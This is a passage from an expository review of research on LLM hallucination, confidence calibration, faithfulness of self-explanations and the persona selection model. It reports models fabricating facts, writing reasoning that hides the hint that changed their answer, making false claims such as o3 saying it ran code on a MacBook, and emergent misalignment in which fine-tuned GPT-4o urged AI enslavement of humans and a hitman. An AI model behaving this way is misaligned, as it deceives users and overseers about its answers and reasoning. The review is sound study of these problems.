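A model can avoid the bound by having a large δ, for example by answering "I don't know" to everything. Such a model would predict text poorly, so pre-training doesn't produce one, but post-training could move a model in that direction. Cossio reports theorems showing that every computable LLM must hallucinate, where a hallucination is any output except the one correct answer, including "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues reply that a system would never hallucinate if it used a database of answers and a calculator, and said "I don't know" to everything else. Both claims are true under their own definitions,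 but the second matters more to users because "I don't know" doesn't mislead them.

Some rare facts are missing from the training text. Calderon and colleagues found that models that answer without reasoning also fail to recall many of the rare facts they have stored.

### Signals that mark a name as known

A model could avoid most fabrications by declining to answer whenever it lacked the fact. Lindsey and colleagues found a mechanism of this sort in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Features that lead to a refusal are active by default, and features that respond to familiar names suppress them. The model didn't recognise the name Michael Batkin, and when asked which sport he plays, it declined to answer. After the researchers activated the features for familiar names, it replied that he plays chess.

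The mechanism fails when the name is familiar but the model lacks the requested fact. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write. A person can also recognise a researcher's name and know little about the researcher, but will often notice that they can't recall a title.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (2026) reports how often ten small open models, with roughly 3 to 14 billion parameters, answered when they should have abstained. The rate ranged from 12.7% for Qwen 9B to 43.3% for Gemma 4B. Larger models were not always better. Llama's rate fell from 33.7% at 3 billion parameters to 22.4% at 8 billion, while Ministral's rose from 25.2% at 3 billion to 38.0% at 14 billion. Tripling the strength of an intervention lowered the rate in all ten models, from 38.0% to 14.7% in Qwen 4B but only from 43.3% to 40.9% in Gemma 4B. At 1,000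 times the strength, the rates for eight of the ten were back near their starting values. The large commercial models of 2026 may behave quite differently.

### Why guessing pays

Kalai and colleagues also asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. They blame such errors on the way developers grade models.

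Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right scores *p* points on average, so guessing is better than abstaining whenever *p* is above zero, even for a birthday picked at random, where *p* is 1/365.

If a test subtracts *k* points for a wrong answer, a guess with probability *p* of being right earns *p* − (1 − *p*)*k* on average, which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*). To make a model answer only when its chance of being right is above a threshold *t*, the test can set *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*), because then *k*/(1 + *k*) = *t*.

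| Answer only above this confidence | Penalty for a wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

(The paper prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.)

The choice of penalty for wrong answers can reverse a ranking. Two hypothetical models both answer 60 of 100 questions correctly and have a 20% chance of guessing each of the other 40. With no penalty, the model that guesses scores 68 on average and the one that abstains scores 60. With a penalty of 3 points per wrong answer, the guesser's average falls to −28, while the other model still scores 60.

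Nine of the ten popular benchmarks that Kalai and colleagues reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know", so models had an incentive to guess. Students bluff on exams for the same reason, but they also learn outside school that making up a fact, such as someone's birthday, leads to embarrassment. Kalai and colleagues propose that existing benchmarks state a confidence threshold and a penalty for wrong answers in each question's instructions, since adding a few separate hallucination tests would leave most of the incentive to guess in place.

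The arithmetic is sound, but it shows only that an incentive exists. Kalai and colleagues did not train one model under both grading schemes, so their paper does not show how much changing the grading would reduce fabrication.

### Calibration in ten questions

A confidence threshold of 75% helps only if the model's confidence reflects how often it is right. If a model is calibrated, about 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right.

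The overview *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) distinguishes calibration from sensitivity, which is whether a model is more confident when it is right than when it is wrong. Here are three imaginary models that each answer ten questions and get six right.

| Model | Confidence and results | Average confidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 80% on five (4 right), 40% on five (2 right) | 60% | 0.71 |
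| Q | 60% on all ten (6 right) | 60% | 0.50 |
| R | 100% on six (all right), 90% on four (none right) | 96% | 1.00 |

The AUC here is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer came with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, counting ties as half. P and Q are both perfectly calibrated, but Q's confidence doesn't help find the four errors. R is overconfident by 36 points, yet anyone who noticed that its 90% answers are the wrong ones could find every error.

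### Probabilities, percentages and tone

A model's confidence can mean the probabilities it assigns to tokens, a number it states on request, or the tone of its prose. Training affects each differently.

Pre-training pushes token probabilities towards calibration. If "Austin" follows a certain passage 80% of the time, the average penalty is lowest when the model gives "Austin" a probability of 0.8. OpenAI's charts for GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions were well calibrated before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. A possible reason, according to *Agentic Large Language Models*, is that the reward models used in post-training tend to favour confident replies.

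The damage may be mostly to calibration and less to sensitivity. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o factual questions with four options. Its raw probabilities were so extreme that calibrating them required a temperature of 4.1, which shrinks odds of 1,000 to 1 between two options to about 5 to 1. But changing the temperature doesn't alter how the answers rank, and the AUC, a measure of sensitivity, was 0.90.

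The confidence LLMs state is usually too high. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models from 2024 and 2025 on six sets of questions and found that on average they stated 88% confidence but got 79% right. Confidence ratings can also be too uniform to be much use. In *Performance of the Large Language Models on the Chinese National Nurse Licensure*, GPT-4o rated its confidence at 8 or more out of 10 on 232 of 237 exam questions. Four of the five answers it rated lower were wrong, so a low rating was a good warning, but readers had no such warning for the 67 errors among the other 232 answers.

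According to research that *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) summarises, when a model states its confidence as a percentage, the figure comes from a computation separate from the token probability. It depends more on how committed the model is to its answer than on whether the answer is correct. Post-training can make these percentages more accurate. The survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026) reports gains when developers reward a model for accurate confidence as well as for correct answers.

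Tone probably carries the least information, because models often express no doubt unless asked. A teaching column from the Association for Psychological Science, *Teaching Metacognition in Humans Versus Artificial Intelligence*, attributes this to training on human ratings, since people generally prefer replies that sound confident. That would explain why a model with useful token probabilities can still write every answer in the same confident tone, which may make readers more confident in it.

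Schneier and Sanders claim that an LLM is just as confident when it is wrong as when it is right. This is therefore nearly true of an LLM's tone. On the nursing exam, it was also nearly true of GPT-4o's confidence ratings, but false of its token probabilities.

### Hard questions and easy ones

People are too confident on hard questions and often not confident enough on easy ones, a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. Michael and colleagues found it in LLMs, using a task whose difficulty they could set precisely. The model receives a person's sex and current minimum age, guesses the age at death, and states the probability that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables supply the true probability. When the guess had to be within one year, the models stated a probability of 34.2% on average, while the true probability was 9.6%.

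The effect can occur without vanity or wishful thinking. If confidence responds only weakly to difficulty, it will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. Michael and colleagues measured this with the slope of overconfidence against difficulty. A slope of 0 means confidence falls as fast as it should as questions get harder, and a slope of 1 means it doesn't fall at all. Claude Haiku 3, from 2024, had a slope of 0.996, so its stated confidence barely changed with difficulty. The average slope was 0.73 for the six chat models and 0.17 for the five reasoning models.

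Reasoning may not account for all of the improvement, because the chat group also contained older and smaller models. *Metacognition in LLMs* reports work in which long reasoning made self-assessment worse. A reasoning model can also estimate the probabilities in a life expectancy task before it replies, which it can't do for a forgotten dissertation title.

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, found that the confidence of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B varied less with difficulty than people's does. Telling the models to answer as an expert or a layman changed their confidence but not their accuracy. Asking for their confidence first, then for the answer in a separate prompt, reduced their overconfidence.

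### People and LLMs on the same task

Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, gave people and chatbots the same tasks and asked them to predict their score beforehand and estimate it afterwards. They weren't told their actual score before making the second estimate. In one study, the people and chatbots guessed what 20 quick sketches showed. In another, they answered 30 questions about life at an unnamed university, such as which of two sports teams had better grades.

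| Task and solver | Correct | Predicted before | Estimated after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches: people | 12.4 | 13.1 | 12.9 |
| Sketches: ChatGPT-4 | 12.5 | 13.2 | 16.1 |
| Sketches: Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.9 | 10.0 | 14.4 |
| University: people | 15.5 | 18.0 | 16.7 |
| University: GPT-4o | 16.3 | 22.7 | 22.9 |
| University: Gemini 2.0 Flash | 16.7 | 17.8 | 20.2 |
| University: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 19.3 | 18.9 | 20.3 |
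| University: Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.1 | 18.0 | 17.5 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash got about one of 20 sketches right, then raised its estimate of its score from 10 to 14. People's estimates moved towards their true scores in both studies. Cash and colleagues suggest that people draw on the experience of doing the task, such as how easily an answer came to mind, and that LLMs have no such experience.

Haiku 3.5 reduced its average error in both of the studies that included it, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 reduced its error on a set of 22 general trivia questions. The data therefore do not support the stronger claim in Carnegie Mellon's news article on the research, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, that only the humans appeared able to adjust.

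People did not always improve either. On those trivia questions they got 11.5 right and afterwards estimated 9.7, which is fewer than they would have expected from coin tosses. Their average error didn't shrink. On the university questions they improved so little that chance could explain it (*p* = 0.07). Only the sketches, therefore, provide clear evidence that people learned.

People also didn't reliably sense which of their answers were wrong. On general trivia, their confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones no better than guessing (AUC 0.50), compared with 0.57 for GPT-4o and 0.65 for Sonnet 3.5. On the sketches, people reached 0.79 and ChatGPT-4 reached 0.76. Across all five studies, the chatbots estimated their overall scores more accurately than people did in 13 of 24 comparisons, and less accurately in 7. These counts favor the chatbots a little, because a hundred runs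 of one model vary less than a hundred different people.

### After being told about a failure

Cash and colleagues gave no feedback during the main task, but Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, told models about every success and failure. They offered each model nine programming contracts in a row, paying $1 for success and charging $1 for failure. They chose the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Before deciding whether to accept each contract, the model estimated its chance of success, with all its earlier results in the context window.

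Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to be selective, accepting about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. But its stated chance of success fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1 hardly changed and earned roughly nothing. After eight contracts, every model still estimated its chance of success at above 50%. The models' decisions were approximately rational given these estimates, so the losses came from overconfidence rather than poor reasoning about money.

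All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked through longer programming tasks without feedback. Of the ten models tested on these tasks, only GPT-4o became much less overconfident. Barkan and colleagues didn't test people, so their results can't show whether people or models learn faster from failure.

Criticism may lower a model's confidence without making that confidence a better guide to which answers are right. In the memory tests of *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026), corrective feedback reduced the odds of a higher confidence rating by about 14%. Once the researchers controlled for other factors, whether an answer was right did not predict its confidence rating.

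### Do LLMs monitor their own errors?

An AUC of 0.90 shows that GPT-4o contains information about its errors, which is evidence against the common claim that LLMs have no error-monitoring at all. But an outside observer had to extract that information. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication* (2025) argues that the true test is whether a model can put its uncertainty into words. Kumaran and colleagues instead tested whether the model uses the information to decide when to answer.

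Researchers had GPT-4o answer 1,000 multiple-choice questions and recorded its confidence in each answer. Later they gave it the same questions with a fifth option, which was to decline to answer.

| GPT-4o | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Must answer | 63.7% | 36.3% | 0% |
| May decline | 30.0% | 13.4% | 56.6% |

The less confident the model had been in the first round, the more often it declined to answer in the second. Confidence predicted whether it declined about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty or its topic and wording did. The model was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence was about 77%.

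This is good evidence against the claim that the model does no monitoring, because the researchers measured its confidence before it could decline to answer. But the monitoring was crude. GPT-4o declined more than half of the questions it would have gotten right, and its accuracy on the questions it did answer rose only from 63.7% to 69.1%. With a penalty of 1 point per error, it would have scored higher by answering everything (27.4 points per 100 questions) than by declining some questions (16.6). With a penalty of 3 points, declining would have cut its losses from 45.2 points to 10.2.

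Kumaran and colleagues also changed the internal activity of Gemma 3 27B by adding a pattern that distinguished confident trials from hesitant ones. The model declined 66.5% of questions when they pushed it towards low confidence and 7.0% when they pushed it towards high confidence. They present this as causal evidence that confidence controls the decision. But they defined a confident trial partly by a low probability on the option to decline, which weakens the evidence. A pattern based on that definition would make the model decline less often even if it had nothing to do with confidence in the answer.

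Whether a model abstains when its confidence is low also depends on the model and the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B declined to answer only 4% of the questions, and the researchers left it out of the analysis. They gave Gemma the instructions they had used for GPT-4o, which said to abstain below a stated confidence threshold. Gemma declined fewer than 5% of the questions when the threshold was below 80%, and only 34.4% when it was above 80%. The researchers then tried 20 paraphrases of the instructions and kept the one that worked best.

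Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, question whether a model's judgment of what it can answer reflects self-knowledge. Their preprint, from the company Pareto AI, covers 20 models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. They asked each model whether it could answer a question, and separately tested whether it could. Then they looked at questions where one model said yes and another said no. If the answers reflected self-knowledge, the model that said yes should have done better on those questions. It did only slightly better, and the advantage disappeared once they accounted for one model being better overall. On factual questions, the models mostly agreed about which were hard and differed in how readily they said yes.

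The two findings are compatible. Moran and Whiting asked for a yes or no before any attempt, whereas Kumaran and colleagues measured the probability of an answer the model had already chosen. Attempting a problem may give a model information that the question alone doesn't. On mathematics, Moran and Whiting's reasoning models worked on the problem before saying whether they could solve it. The researchers excluded this as a shortcut, but it is a sensible way for a user to get a better estimate.

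Even a shared sense of which questions are hard is useful. All three chatbots could have used it to recognize that the title of a 2001 dissertation is an obscure fact. But when Claude predicts that it can answer a question and Gemini predicts that it can't, that alone is little reason to trust Claude's answer more.

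## Explanations people and models give of their own reasoning

A model's explanation of why it gave an answer is harder to check than its stated confidence. Anyone can compare the confidence with the model's results, but the explanation concerns what happened inside the model.

An explanation is plausible if it seems likely to someone who hasn't checked it, and faithful if it reports what produced the answer. Suppose a manager turns down a job applicant just before lunch.

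| The manager's explanation | Actual cause | Plausible | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|
| "She lacked experience" | Her lack of experience | yes | yes |
| "She lacked experience" | His hunger | yes | no |
| "I was hungry" | His hunger | no | yes |
| "Her surname was too long" | His hunger | no | no |

The first two rows contain the same words, so a listener can't tell which explanation is faithful. To find out, someone has to change one thing, such as the applicant's experience or the time of the interview, and see whether the decision changes.

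*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) turns this test into a measure. Researchers insert a detail into a prompt and record, as 1 or 0, whether the model's decision changes (influence) and whether its explanation mentions the detail (mention). A faithful explanation mentions the detail if and only if it changed the decision, so the two values should correlate over many prompts. In an invented example, 20 of 100 insertions change the decision, and the model mentions 15 of those 20 and 10 of the other 80. The correlation is 0.58. A model that mentioned every insertion would never omit a real cause, but readers couldn't tell from its explanations which insertions had changed its decisions.

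### Reasons people invent

People often fail this test too. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments that changed people's behaviour in ways they could not report. In one, by Zimbardo and colleagues, people took painful electric shocks during a learning task and then repeated the task with more shocks. The experimenter gave some of them a good reason to go on by saying that the research was very important, and told the others only that he was curious. The second group learned faster on the repeat and showed weaker skin responses to the shocks, as if they had persuaded themselves that the shocks weren't so bad. Yet they did not rate the shocks as significantly less painful.

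A pain rating may miss a small change. An experiment by Bem and McConnell is better evidence because the researchers had a record of people's earlier opinions. People wrote essays against their own opinions, and those who believed they had chosen to do so moved towards the view in the essay. When asked what they had thought a week earlier, they reported their new opinion.

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behaviour by judging what would plausibly cause it, much as an onlooker would. Such explanations are accurate when the real cause is both noticeable and plausible. They accepted that people are sometimes right about their reasons, but thought this was because people's theories about the causes happened to fit. Lecture slides from MIT OpenCourseWare overstate their paper by reducing it to the claim that "we have no idea" how our higher-order thinking works.

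In 1931, Norman Maier gave people a puzzle in which they had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach both at once. Many solved it soon after Maier brushed against a cord and set it swinging, but most did not mention this hint when they explained how they had solved it.

In Nisbett and Wilson's best-known study, shoppers compared identical pairs of stockings. They tended to choose the pair on the right but said they chose it for its quality. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the usual sceptical readings of this case misunderstand what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper might report a real preference accurately and still not know that the position of the stockings caused it. Introspection would then be more reliable about what people prefer than about why they prefer it.

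Studies of choice blindness cast doubt on people's stated preferences as well as their reasons for them. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then secretly handed them the other photograph and asked for their reasons. People didn't notice most of the swaps, and they justified choices they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

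### How Claude added 36 and 59

Lindsey and colleagues found a similar mismatch when they traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. The model used two routes at once. One used the numbers' approximate sizes to estimate a sum near 92. The other used only the last digits. Its features respond to adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9, and they favour a sum ending in 5. Together the two routes gave 95.

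The researchers then asked the model how it had got the answer. Its explanation was that it had added the ones to get 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. The researchers traced the answer in this conversation and found the same features as before, so the explanation was plausible but unfaithful. One part was close to the truth, since the model did use the fact that 6 + 9 ends in 5.

This evidence comes from one sum in one model from 2024, and the tracing method uses an imperfect substitute for the model's own components. An experiment on the model itself supports part of the account. The same last-digit features were active when the model predicted 1995 as the year in a journal citation, and replacing them with features for 9 + 9 changed the prediction to 1998.

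Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the model learned to add and to explain addition in different ways. Training adjusted its parameters until it produced correct sums, regardless of the method it used. It learned to explain sums by imitating people's explanations in its training text, which usually describe carrying.

Reasoning that a model writes before it answers can also misrepresent how it reached the answer, even though the model can use those steps. The researchers gave Claude mathematics problems along with an answer that the user had supposedly reached. In one problem, Claude always calculated the square root of 64 correctly and reached the right answer, whatever the user had suggested. In another, it worked backwards from the user's answer to produce steps that led to it.

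### Planted hints

Hint experiments look for this kind of unfaithfulness on a larger scale, using only the model's text:

1. The researchers ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer.
2. They ask it again with a hint that points to a wrong option.
3. They keep the cases in which the model switches to that option.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

Chen and colleagues found in 2025 that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged such hints only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Young repeated the experiment in *Lie to Me* (2026) with 12 open-weight models and 498 questions. One hint was that a Stanford professor favoured the answer, another that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation, and a third that someone had got it from the answer key without permission. The hints that added text changed 10,276 answers. Young used two methods to decide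 whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint.

| Model | Acknowledged, Claude Sonnet 4 as judge | Acknowledged, keywords and three other LLMs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 89.9% | 97.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 84.9% | 94.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 74.8% | 94.8% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 68.3% | 98.9% |
| QwQ-32B | 56.3% | 66.5% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 39.7% | 37.1% |
| All 12 models | 69.7% | 82.6% |

The results of the two methods differ most for the professor hint. Claude judged that the reasoning acknowledged it in 53.9% of cases, compared with 97.3% for the keyword search. The keyword search counted any mention of the professor's opinion, but Claude had to decide whether the answer depended on it. The models probably mentioned the professor nearly every time, but often presented the answer as their own conclusion.

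By Claude's count, the models acknowledged the supposed earlier conversation least often, in 35.5% of cases. Some of the explanations that left it out may still be faithful. Only about 11% of answers changed with this hint, and Young ran each question once with the hint and once without. If a model would have switched to the hinted option by chance in 2% of runs, nearly a fifth of the changes would have been unrelated to the hint.

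DeepSeek-R1's rise from 39% to 74.8% isn't evidence of progress, because Young's hints were more explicit and the judge accepted a broader range of acknowledgements. The experiment also tests only half of the definition of faithfulness, because it leaves out cases where the hint made no difference. A model that cited every hint would therefore score 100%.

Readers who see only the final answer learn much less. A keyword search found mentions of the hint in about 87.5% of the written reasoning but in only 28.6% of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0.0%. Young suggests that models systematically suppress acknowledgement of the hint. A simpler explanation is that the prompt asked them to select one answer and didn't ask for an explanation.

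### Predicting a model from its explanations

Planted hints are becoming less useful as a test because the strongest models follow them less often. In *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026) instead tested whether an explanation helps someone predict what the model will do next. They gave 18 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, short descriptions of patients, employees and other cases, and had them make a yes-or-no decision about each. A second LLM saw the decision and predicted what the first would decide in a case that differed in at most two details. It made one prediction without the first model's explanation and one with it.

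The researchers' score is the share of prediction error that the explanations remove, (*A*₁ − *A*₀)/(1 − *A*₀), where *A*₀ is the accuracy of the predictions without the explanations and *A*₁ the accuracy with them. If explanations raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 percentage points of error, for a score of 30%. The 18 models scored between 11.0% and 36.5%, so their explanations contained useful information about their behaviour.

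Most of the information in the models' explanations did not depend on self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer, the score fell by only 1.7 to 4.3 points. For the GPT-5 models, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A sensible outsider's guess about why a patient might have heart disease was therefore nearly as useful as the model's own explanation, much as Nisbett and Wilson would have predicted for people. The small remaining advantage of a model's own explanation appeared in all five model families. It also appeared in the Gemma 3 models, which do no separate reasoning that they could have summarised.

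Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were highly misleading, meaning that all five of the LLMs making predictions got the next case wrong after reading them. The rate for GPT-5.2 was 7.7%. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car drive on and kill four men instead of swerving into four women, and explained that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. Explanations were least useful on moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6.0%, compared with 42.8% for predicting diabetes.

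### Injected thoughts

The small advantage of a model's own explanations raises the question of whether the model has any access to its internal states. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested this by changing those states. To find a pattern for a word such as "dust", he recorded a Claude model's internal activity on the prompt "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average activity for other words. He then added this pattern to the model's activity while asking whether it detected an injected thought and, if so, what the thought was about.

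Lindsey counts a correct report as introspection only if it meets three further conditions. The report has to depend on the internal state, so that a different state would lead to a different report. The model can't have inferred the state by reading its own earlier output. The model also has to recognize that it is in that state, since a model strongly pushed towards the word "love" might output "I am thinking about love" without recognizing any such state. Asking for a yes or no first makes this less likely, though Lindsey acknowledges that his tests don't rule it out directly.

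Claude Opus 4.1, released in August 2025, detected and named the injected concept in about 20% of trials at the best injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. In 100 trials with no injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections also didn't make it answer yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general bias towards "yes" does not explain the result.

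Failures were far more common. When Lindsey injected "ocean", for example, the model denied noticing anything and added that the ocean remained calm. Even successful reports contained details he couldn't verify, such as the claim that Orion and the Big Dipper had appeared "vividly". When he didn't describe the experiment and asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested introspection.

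Another of his tests resembles choice blindness. He put the word "bread" into the model's reply where it made no sense, then asked whether the word was intended. The model normally called it an accident. But if he injected the "bread" pattern into the model's activity before the word appeared, the model accepted the word as intentional. Its judgment therefore relied on something in its earlier activity, and a false trace there could make that judgment wrong.

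Later work in 2026 found similar abilities in models other than Claude. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) tested 500 concepts on Google's Gemma 3 27B. For 242 of them, the model detected the injection at least 32% of the time. To test separately whether the model could name the concept, the researchers began its reply with a statement that it had detected a thought. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers removed the injection before asking about it. They could still recover up to 1.66 bits of information about which of nine concepts they had injected, or 52% of the maximum. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (September 2026) identifies some internal components that affect whether a model reports an injection and others that affect where the model locates the injection.

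These experiments are good evidence that some models can occasionally detect an artificial disturbance, but explaining an ordinary answer is a different task. To describe its addition correctly, Claude would have had to report two routes that it uses all the time and that would not have seemed unusual.

### Training, memory and outside checks

When people and LLMs can't identify their real reasons, both give standard ones learned from people. These have a fair chance of being right for a person, because other people's minds work in roughly the same way, but an LLM's methods may be quite different. Further training could reduce this problem. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* describes rewarding a model when its explanation mentions an inserted detail that changed its decision, or leaves out one that did not.

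A person also keeps a memory of making a decision, including how it felt and what else was going on, although Bem and McConnell's participants show how easily such memories change. An LLM has the text of the conversation and, through attention, can draw on some of its internal activity from earlier in that text. In a new conversation it has neither, so if a user pastes in last week's answer and asks for the reasons, the model can only infer what might have led to it.

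Outsiders, however, can check an LLM far more thoroughly than they can check a person. They can give it the same case a hundred times with only the patient's age changed, and it won't remember the earlier versions, whereas the manager in the first example would recognise the applicant. Researchers can also record and alter the internal activity of open-weight models. Most users of commercial models can't, but they can still repeat a question.

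### Explanations as arguments

*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), a position paper with no experiments, describes LLMs' explanations of their own answers as highly plausible and questionably faithful, but possibly still useful for making decisions. It doubts their faithfulness partly on the grounds that LLMs have no access to the processes that produce their output. Lindsey's results suggest that this is too absolute, though access that works a fifth of the time under ideal conditions is little help to a user. The paper also argues that asking for an explanation can change the decision, and that models may offer reasons that please the user.

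Herrewijnen and colleagues are also sceptical of tests that alter a prompt and check whether the answer changes, because removing a comma may change an LLM's answer. This is a fair criticism of experiments that run each prompt once, but repeating the prompts and including harmless changes as a control would largely address it.

They propose three uses for the explanations:

- An LLM can translate the technical output of other explanation methods into ordinary language, with a check that it hasn't added or dropped a cause.
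- It can give a decision-maker arguments to weigh. A doctor might get the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and then make the diagnosis alone.
- Several models can contribute different points of view to a discussion that people settle.

The paper is not entirely consistent about whether these uses require faithfulness. It states that nobody can safely act on an unfaithful explanation, but it also recommends treating explanations as arguments instead of accounts of the model's reasoning. An argument can be useful without being faithful. If a model's explanation for a diagnosis cites the patient's high blood pressure, the doctor can measure it and judge whether it supports the diagnosis, even if the model reached the diagnosis another way. The doctor needs expertise to judge this, since readers often find an explanation persuasive even when the answer is wrong.

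The paper also suggests that explanations could help people audit and contest automated decisions, but for that purpose they must be faithful. Suppose a model rejects a loan application because of the applicant's postcode but gives low income as the reason. The applicant could find a better-paid job, apply again and be rejected again. An auditor would learn more by submitting the application several times with a higher income, then several times with a different postcode, than by reading the explanation.

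## When treating an assistant as a person predicts its behaviour

An auditor can submit the same loan application to a model many times, but most users can't test a model so thoroughly. They often predict its behaviour as they would a person's, by judging its character and asking what someone like that would do. For example, a colleague who pads one expenses claim will probably pad another. This reasoning can work on an LLM only if something in the system behaves like a character with lasting traits.

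### The persona selection model

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) argues that treating an assistant as a person can predict its behaviour because of how the assistant is trained. In pre-training, the network learns to predict text, which often requires some model of the characters in it. In one of the paper's examples, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and predicting the rest of the story requires some model of David's motives. The training text is full of real people, fictional characters and imaginary robots, so the network learns to simulate many characters, or personas. Post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant, whose lines the user reads.

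In this theory, each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like. If *x* is a request and *y* is the reply in the training example, the probability of a character *c* changes roughly as in Bayes' rule, where ∝ means "is proportional to":

P(*c* | *x*, *y*) ∝ P(*y* | *x*, *c*) × P(*c*)

In an invented example, the Assistant starts with a 99% probability of being a helpful programmer and a 1% probability of being a malicious one. A helpful programmer leaves an unexplained security hole in 1% of programs, and a malicious one in 50%. One faulty program raises the probability of malice to 34%, and a second raises it to 96%. If the user had asked for faulty code to use in a security class, both characters would have written it, so the probabilities would hardly have changed. Real training adjusts parameters without computing these probabilities, but according to the theory, the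 result is similar.

The theory requires separating claims about the character from claims about the network. "Claude prefers not to answer harmful requests" describes the character, as "Hamlet hesitates" describes Hamlet, while "Claude 3.5 Haiku adds numbers by two routes at once" describes the network. A true statement about the character can help predict the next reply, but it doesn't show that the network has preferences or feelings. *Where is the Mind?* (2026), a philosophy paper, also treats the model as a simulator and the assistant as a privileged persona. It adds that many characters a model can play may be too unstable to count as personas.

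### A blazer, a laptop and a panic

A Claude model running a small shop told a customer that it would deliver products in person, wearing a navy blue blazer and a red tie. Marks and colleagues attribute this to the many human characters in the training text, whose traits can slip into the Assistant. They give the same explanation for why Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote of "our ancestors" when someone asked why humans crave sugar. The blazer could also be ordinary fabrication, since messages about deliveries often contain such details and a model can make them up as readily as it makes up the title of a dissertation. The theory also works better as an explanation after the fact than as a prediction, because a user who thought of Claude as a helpful AI would not have expected it to say it would wear clothes.

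OpenAI's o3, a reasoning model from 2025, sometimes claimed to have run code on its own MacBook Pro. It also blamed a mistake on copying a number by hand from a screen where the digits ran onto a second line. On the persona account, the network was simulating a human programmer. But o3 may instead have been imitating how programmers explain their results, as Claude did when it described carrying the 1. If so, such claims should appear mainly when someone asks how the model got an answer, whereas the persona account predicts human details in other replies too. The sugar answer slightly favours the persona account, though a model could also produce it by copying text about sugar cravings, most of which people wrote.

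Claude models express distress when users repeatedly make harmful requests. Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its decisions seemed to get worse when it did. A theory based on human characters predicts both, because a person in those situations might react that way. Marks and colleagues know of nothing in Claude's post-training that directly rewards such expressions. However, *The persona selection model*, Anthropic's summary of their post, mentions that the company trains Claude to respond warmly and empathetically, which might lead it to use emotional language in other situations too.

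Evidence from inside models favours pre-training as the origin of the Assistant's distress. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) found that researchers could detect emotional content just as accurately from the internal activity of models without post-training as from that of finished assistants. This shows that networks learn to represent emotion during pre-training, but they could also use that ability simply to follow a sad story. The finding doesn't establish whether the Assistant's distress comes from the same source, or whether anything in the system feels distress.

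### Insecure code and hostile answers

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) reported surprising evidence for the theory in *Nature*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks, each answered with insecure code and no mention of the flaw. The model learned to write insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also began to answer ordinary questions with hostility, claiming that AI should enslave humans and suggesting that a user who was fed up with their husband hire a hitman.

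Researchers call this emergent misalignment. On eight selected questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile in ways its developers did not want. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers, while GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the same kind of training. These rates depend heavily on the questions. Nadaf (2026) points out in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* that the original study found a rate of only 6% on a broader set of 48 questions.

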